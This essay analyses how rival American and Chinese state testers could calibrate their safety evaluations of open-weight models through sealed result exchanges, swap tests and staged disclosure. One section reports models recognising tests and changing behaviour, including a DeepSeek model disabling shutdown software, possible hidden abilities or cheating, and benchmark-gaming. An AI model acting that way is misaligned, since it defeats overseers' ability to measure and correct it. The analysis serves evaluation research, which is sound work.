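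The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. This precaution is sensible, since the allied institutes found a faulty parser in their pilot by comparing logs privately. But readers cannot tell whether either company softened its findings after seeing the other's. Rival states could catch errors privately and still let readers see any changes. They would seal their results first, then reveal them to each other and look for errors together. Finally, they would publish the original scores next to any corrected ones, with a reason for each correction.

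OpenAI and Anthropic apparently came close to a repeat in 2026, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, gives the reported terms: a legally binding agreement, access to each other's commercial models, and a promise not to keep data from the tests. Rai described the talks as continuing on 22 September. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote on an investors' website that the deal had fallen through at the contracts stage. Testers of open-weight models would not need a contract for access, but would still need to agree on how to handle each other's results.

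### What disclosure gives away

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage, for example through a back door in shared software. They judge cooperation on verification methods and shared protocols less risky than cooperation on evaluations or infrastructure.

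Parallel testing of open-weight models avoids some of the risks of evaluations, because neither side has to give the other access to its testing systems. A sealed exchange is also close to the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues favour, since it consists mostly of a protocol and a way to verify that nobody has changed a file. The greater danger comes afterwards, when a tester may have to reveal how it got its results in order to explain them.

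*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts such information by whether it is proprietary and whether a leak could improve a competitor's AI or help someone misuse it. By these criteria, evaluation standards and software can readily be shared. Each institute should decide case by case whether to share detailed evaluation methods and the results of tests on released models. Pre-release test results are too sensitive to share with the network before the model is released. Thurnherr was writing about friendly institutes, so rivals should be at least as cautious. She also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

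For American and Chinese testers, this reasoning suggests three levels:

| Level | What belongs there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Scores with margins of error, file hashes, token limits, attempts, counting rules, logs from harmless public tests | Readers need them to interpret or repeat a test |
| Share in confidence | General elicitation methods, grading guides, retired harmless tasks, causes of failed runs | They can explain a gap, but could also help a developer |
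| Do not exchange | Working exploits, biological protocols, transcripts containing either, secret tasks still in use, details of national infrastructure | They could help an attacker or ruin the test |

Proprietary information matters less here than in Thurnherr's scheme, because the developer has already published the weights. However, rivals are less able to rely on each other to keep information confidential, so a tester should share something at the middle level only if it could tolerate a leak to the other country's developers and security agencies.

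Publishing some scores could also help people misuse the models. If a report named the open-weight model that was best at a particular step in making a pathogen, a malicious reader would know which one to download. The testers could publish only a broad category for such scores, such as one of Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones, and seal the exact figure, which they could open later if a dispute arose.

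### Whether better tests help a rival build better models

Critics can object that good tests also help developers. A team that can measure an ability precisely can tell which changes to its model improve it, so a rival with a better hacking test could train a model to hack better. Elicitation methods are even more directly useful for development. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which testers use and which some developers now build into their reasoning models' system prompts. The country with the better tests and models would have more to lose from sharing.

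The objection is strong for secret tasks and new elicitation methods, but much weaker for scores. A developer told that its model solved 35 percent of some hidden tasks learns little about how to reach 50 percent. Thurnherr warns that even results can help a competitor identify a promising line of research, but most of that information is already available when anyone can test the model. Some methods are also too ordinary to protect. If CAISI told Shanghai AI Laboratory that an agent needs more than 30 messages to solve a hard hacking task, the laboratory would improve its measurements but learn almost nothing about how to build a model.

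Some tests are safer to share than others. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers often train towards whatever a prominent test measures. If a test measures how well a model resists misuse, everyone would be safer if a rival's developers trained towards it. They also recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. By the same reasoning, a test of whether a model resists hijacking is easier to share than a test of whether it can attack a network.

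The institutes also have a scientific reason to hold some methods back. Thurnherr warns that institutes which share too much may become a "monoculture", all working in the same way. If CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory adopted one another's prompts, tools and graders, their scores would converge, but they would also make the same mistakes. They should therefore explain their methods only after both have sealed their results, and keep some of their tasks and graders separate in the next round.

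## What agreement and divergence would and would not reveal

Once the testers have opened each other's sealed files, they can compare scores across many models and tests. A single gap between their scores can have many causes, but the pattern of gaps rules some out. In the table, A is again an American tester and B a Chinese one.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Follow-up that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
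| A similar gap on every model | Stricter grading, different token limits, harder tasks, a fault in one tester's set-up | Both grade the same harmless answers, then rerun public tasks with each other's limits |
| A gap on one country's models only | Favouritism, the language of the prompts, tasks that leaked into training data, a wrong template or precision | Run the tasks in both languages, write new ones, compare token probabilities, add models from a third country |
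| A gap on safeguards but not on capabilities | Different ideas of harm, a filter on one tester's host, stronger jailbreaks, prompts that look more like a test | Grade each other's answers with the names removed, then run both set-ups on downloaded weights |
| A gap on long agent tasks only | Different tools, message limits or ways of handling long inputs | Rescore finished runs at several limits, then swap harnesses |
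| Close agreement | Both are right, both make the same error, or different errors cancel out | Compare results task by task, use reference samples, put far more elicitation into one run |

A constant gap between A's and B's scores causes the fewest problems, because both still rank the models in the same order. The gap matters when a government ties a rule to an absolute score. If a model becomes restricted once it solves 35 percent of some tasks, a 5-point difference between testers will decide whether models near that limit are restricted.

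If A's and B's results differ only on Chinese models, the difference will look like favouritism, so the testers should check more ordinary causes first. Each developer has its own chat template, so a template fault would normally affect only one company's models. If A and B disagree in the same way about models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, the prompt language, the grading or favouritism becomes a more likely cause.

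The cause of a safeguard gap is hard to trace when several settings differ at once. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two set-ups of the same model. One ran on Moonshot's service, with reasoning and the company's filter on. The other ran from the official weights at another host, with reasoning off and no filter. If A had used one set-up and B the other, a difference in refusals could have come from the filter, the reasoning mode or the host. They would have to change one setting at a time to find out which.

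For long agent tasks, the testers may be able to use their existing logs to check whether different token limits caused a gap in their scores. If tester A allowed 5 million tokens per attempt and tester B allowed 1 million, A can count how many of its successes came within the first million. If that count matches B's score, the limit explains the gap.

### The swap test

These checks may still leave a gap unexplained, because A's staff always run A's harness on A's machines. In a swap test, each tester also runs the other's harness on the same model and public tasks, which gives four scores instead of two. The table below shows three invented outcomes. In each, A initially reports that the model solved 40 percent of the tasks, and B reports 28 percent.

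| Outcome | A runs A's harness | B runs A's harness | A runs B's harness | B runs B's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap follows the harness | 40 | 38 | 30 | 28 |
| The gap follows the operator | 40 | 30 | 38 | 28 |
| One score stands alone | 40 | 29 | 29 | 28 |

In the top row, the model scores 10 points higher with A's harness than with B's, whoever runs it, and 2 points higher when A runs the test than when B does, whichever harness is used. These differences add up to the original 12-point gap. Since most of the gap comes from the harness, the testers should look for the cause in the tools, limits or answer parsing, and neither has reason to accuse the other.

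In the middle row, A's score is 10 points higher than B's with either harness, so the main cause is something other than the harnesses they exchanged. A and B may have used different weights files, inference engines or chips, or one of them may have misreported both of its scores. Comparing hashes and token probabilities would test the innocent explanations.

The important result in the bottom row is that B could not reproduce A's score with A's own harness. Averages would obscure this by attributing 6 points to the harness and 6 to the operator. A may have left something out of the package, such as a rule for retrying failed runs, or its 40 percent score may have been lucky or false. Since the tasks are public, A can hand over the complete logs and run the test again.

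Chance can obscure all these patterns. With one attempt at each of Cybench's 40 tasks, the standard error of each score could be as large as 7.5 points. The estimated harness effect would be equally uncertain, so a 10-point effect could be due to chance. Ten attempts per task would cut the standard error to 2.4 points or less.

There is no public record of two state testers running a swap test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a similar crossed design for another purpose. Six models judged whether records of real conversations with six models came from a test. The identity of the judge explained 27 percent of the variation in the verdicts, the identity of the model in the conversation explained 11 percent, and particular pairings explained only 3 percent. The study could not have separated these effects if each judge had read only its own conversations. A and B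 have the same problem when each runs only its own harness.

A swap is easiest when the software is already public. CAISI ran its agent tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro with the standard agent in Inspect, an open harness that UK AISI built, so a tester in Shanghai could install the same agent without asking permission. Private software could contain a back door, so B should run it on an isolated machine that holds none of B's secret tasks.

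### Why agreement can mislead

A swap test cannot expose a fault that both harnesses share. Agreement between testers is reassuring only to the extent that they could have made different mistakes.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of two testers has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a shared fault that makes every tester miss the ability, and otherwise each has an 11 percent chance of missing it independently. Each tester's overall chance of missing it is still about 20 percent, but the chance that both miss it rises to about 11 percent. Adding more testers cannot bring the chance that they all miss it below 10 percent.

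American and British testers probably share more faults with each other than with Chinese testers, because they share software and have worked together. Their clearest link to the Chinese testers is their use of the same public benchmarks. CAISI, the allied institutes, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia have all used Cybench. A broken task in Cybench would lower the scores they all record, and a developer that trained a model on its published solutions would raise that model's score in all their tests. Agreement between separate tests is better evidence. Shanghai AI Laboratory built its own test of autonomous attacks, PACEbench, and UK AISI has The Last Ones. If both tests ranked the same models in the same order, a faulty task would be very unlikely to be the reason.

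Testers may also share a grader. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a new family of open models, describes safety tests on 88 sets of English tasks. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded all 16,458 answers from each model tested, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Using one grader makes the comparison between models consistent. But if American and Chinese institutes both chose this grader, they would both miss any kind of harmful answer that it fails to flag.

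Perhaps the most likely error for state testers to share is eliciting too little of a model's capability, because they test many models and cannot tune their software for each one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that agents recovered poorly from failed attempts. This may be a weakness of the models, or partly of the simple agent software around them, which a determined attacker would improve.

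In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, LatchBio, a biology software company, examined 2,544 of Kimi K3's attempts at biology tasks. The model kept referring to a "grader", even where there was none, and used many tokens guessing what the test's author wanted. This habit could lower its score with any tester who limits tokens, so two testers with similar limits could agree on a score that is too low.

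### Whether models recognise the tests

If a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response, every tester whose tests it recognises may get the same misleading result. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

Li and colleagues, who include two UK AISI researchers, measured how well eight American and four Chinese models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the person seemed to have a genuine need. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8.

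The team then calculated AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

| Developer | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
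| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76, 0.87 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba | V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

All twelve models did much better than guessing. The Chinese models scored within the American range but below the best American models. This ranking is uncertain because the choice of questions alone could change a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. The figures above also do not include the team's correction for differences in writing style between the models in the real conversations.

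Three leading American models easily spotted familiar tests, giving an average score above 0.83 to records from the benchmarks the team examined, which included Cybench. The wording of the question again affected the results. Opus 4.6 classed Cybench records as tests 60 percent of the time when asked one question and at least 95 percent when asked another.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

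Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found much wider differences when it put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent for evaluation awareness, compared with 60 percent for Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for GLM-5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The article counts a model as aware if it recognised the scenario and adjusted its response, so the figures cannot be compared with AUROC. V4 Pro recognised the fiction in its written reasoning but did not act on this consistently.

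A small change to the prompt may affect such results. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* covers similar scenarios and reports that most open-weight models hardly ever mentioned being tested. Even capable models stopped showing awareness when the system prompt no longer included instructions about reflecting on their own thinking. American and Chinese testers using different prompts could therefore disagree about whether the same model recognises tests.

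Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning, and in 2 percent when told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in normal use.

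The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Bharadwaj, who summarises work by UK AISI and the research company Goodfire, writes that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

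A model that recognises it is being tested could also distort the results of a capability test in either direction, by hiding an ability or by cheating. Testers therefore cannot assume that their results are too favourable and subtract a fixed amount.

A and B could check whether a gap in their safeguard results arose because the model recognised one side's tests more often than the other's. They would show the model records from both sides' harmless tests and compare how often it classed each side's records as tests. If the model looked safer in B's tests and also recognised them more often, B's result would deserve less trust. The check is cheap, since repeating most of the experiments in *EvalDetectBench* cost about $2,600.

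Open weights allow a more direct check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method worked on behaviour that the researchers had deliberately trained into the model, and may work less well on behaviour that arose on its own. With a closed model, only the developer, or someone it gives internal access, can try this method.

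### From open models to closed ones

Parallel testing would be far more valuable if it also helped rivals trust each other's claims about closed models, which include the most capable American systems. Suppose states A and B have compared their results on a dozen open-weight models, explained the differences and done well on reference samples. A then announces that a new closed American model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. B has good reason to trust A's method on the open models, but to believe the announcement, B must also assume that the method works on a stronger model, that A tested the system actually in use, and that A reported the result honestly.

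The difference in ability weakens the assumption about method. In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI rates the model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. On that scale, V4 Pro should solve about 7 percent of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. Each such task gives only about a quarter as much information about V4 Pro as about GPT-5.5, so A and B could agree closely on V4 Pro without having checked much of the range where GPT-5.5 operates. Stronger models may also bring new sources of error, such as a greater ability to recognise tests. In each American model family that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model was the best at this.

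Filters on hosted services are another obstacle. The Decoder reports that when CAISI and UK AISI compared Kimi K3 with leading American closed models, they tested the American models with the filters switched off. The American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks. A Chinese tester who bought access as a customer could not check that result, because the filters would be on and a refusal would not show whether the model had the ability. The developer could also change the filters or the model the day after a test.

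Each side will probably also withhold some of its elicitation methods. If A uses its ordinary harness in the exchange and a better one in private, B learns only how accurate the ordinary harness is. A could then test a closed model with the ordinary harness and truthfully report a low score, while knowing that the model scores higher with its private methods.

A tester's record of honest reports on open models does not prove that it would report honestly when nobody could check its results. A tester that planned to lie only in those cases would report just as accurately on open models as an honest one.

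An American tester who doubted a Chinese claim about a closed model would often find little else to compare it with, because Chinese developers publish few safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models, open and closed, from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those had results available by the launch date. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure.

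Access would help but not guarantee a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an Anthropic document about an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. The model had appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Whether strong open models will keep coming

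The stronger the open models are, the less rivals have to extrapolate, and in July 2026 the outlook seemed good. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as one of the largest open-weight models ever released. Moonshot announced it on 16 July, and British and American testers examined it before the weights were public. Agarwal's audit of 10 August used the official weights, so outsiders waited a few weeks at most for them.

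Z.ai likewise let selected partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Such early access delays parallel testing but doesn't prevent it, unless an evaluation goes badly and the developer decides not to publish the weights.

Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, argue that the warning signs that make a developer pause should be stricter for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer loses control of an open model once it is released. If Chinese companies follow this advice, they will hold back the models with the most dangerous abilities, which are the ones on which rival governments would most want to compare findings.

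Beijing has sent mixed political signals about open release. The day after Kimi K3's announcement, Xi urged his audience at a Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also voiced concern about how AI is advancing. The Wire China (2026), which reports the speech, suggests that limits on open release may now be necessary. MacCarthy also reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, though Z.ai later published GLM-5.3.

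Model size may limit testing even if releases continue. Kimi K3's official weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, even in a 4-bit format. A tester would need at least ten Nvidia H200 chips just to load them, and more to run long tasks. Many universities that might act as independent checkers cannot afford that hardware.

Other countries could supply some models. The Institute of Foundation Models, at a university in Abu Dhabi, built the *K2-Horizon* family. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as Kimi K3. It would be a useful neutral reference when A and B disagree about one country's models, but a poor substitute if the strongest Chinese models were no longer open-weight.

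Testers could keep using the files they already have to train staff and check new harnesses, but these files would quickly become less relevant. On CAISI's scale, the best models gained about 460 points, or about 57 a month, in the roughly eight months between GPT-5, which performed about as well as V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5. At that rate, a year without stronger open models would widen the gap between open models and the best models by about 690 points, which is a roughly fiftyfold change in the odds of solving a task.

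### Whether calibration would help a later agreement

The best argument that joint testing would help is that governments may later gain access to closed models, perhaps after a serious incident, and would then need a method quickly. If A and B agreed to admit each other's testers to a secure site, they would already have a common specification, a harness that both had run and a record of how much their scores normally differ. Without these, they might spend the first months arguing about token limits while the model became obsolete. The nuclear precedent supports this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union compared their methods in 1988 and signed verification protocols less than two years later.

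Calibration could also allow delayed checks. A could seal its detailed results on a closed model, together with the tasks. Open models have lately trailed closed ones by months, so an open model of similar strength might soon appear. A would then retire the harmless tasks and give them to B, which could run them on the open model to see whether they were as difficult as A had claimed. This would test A's tasks and scale, but not its score for the closed model. B could check that score directly if the developer later published the closed model's weights, which, as Tse and colleagues point out, it can do at any time. The prospect of such a check might discourage A from lying.

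The opposing argument is that calibration solves the easier problem and may lead governments to believe they have solved the harder one. If American and Chinese testers agree on twelve models, officials may put too much trust in one side's statement about a thirteenth that only it can run. Delayed checks would often come too late, because an agreement to restrict a dangerous model has to work while the model is new. Either government could also delay talks on access by demanding more rounds of calibration first, much as some American officials used the dispute over measuring nuclear explosions to put off a test ban.

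Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of agreement. Calibration would help an agreement that gives testers access to closed models, but would do very little for one that relies on each side's word. The nuclear precedent is of the first kind, because each government let the other's scientists into its own test site. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the other comparable access to a closed AI model.
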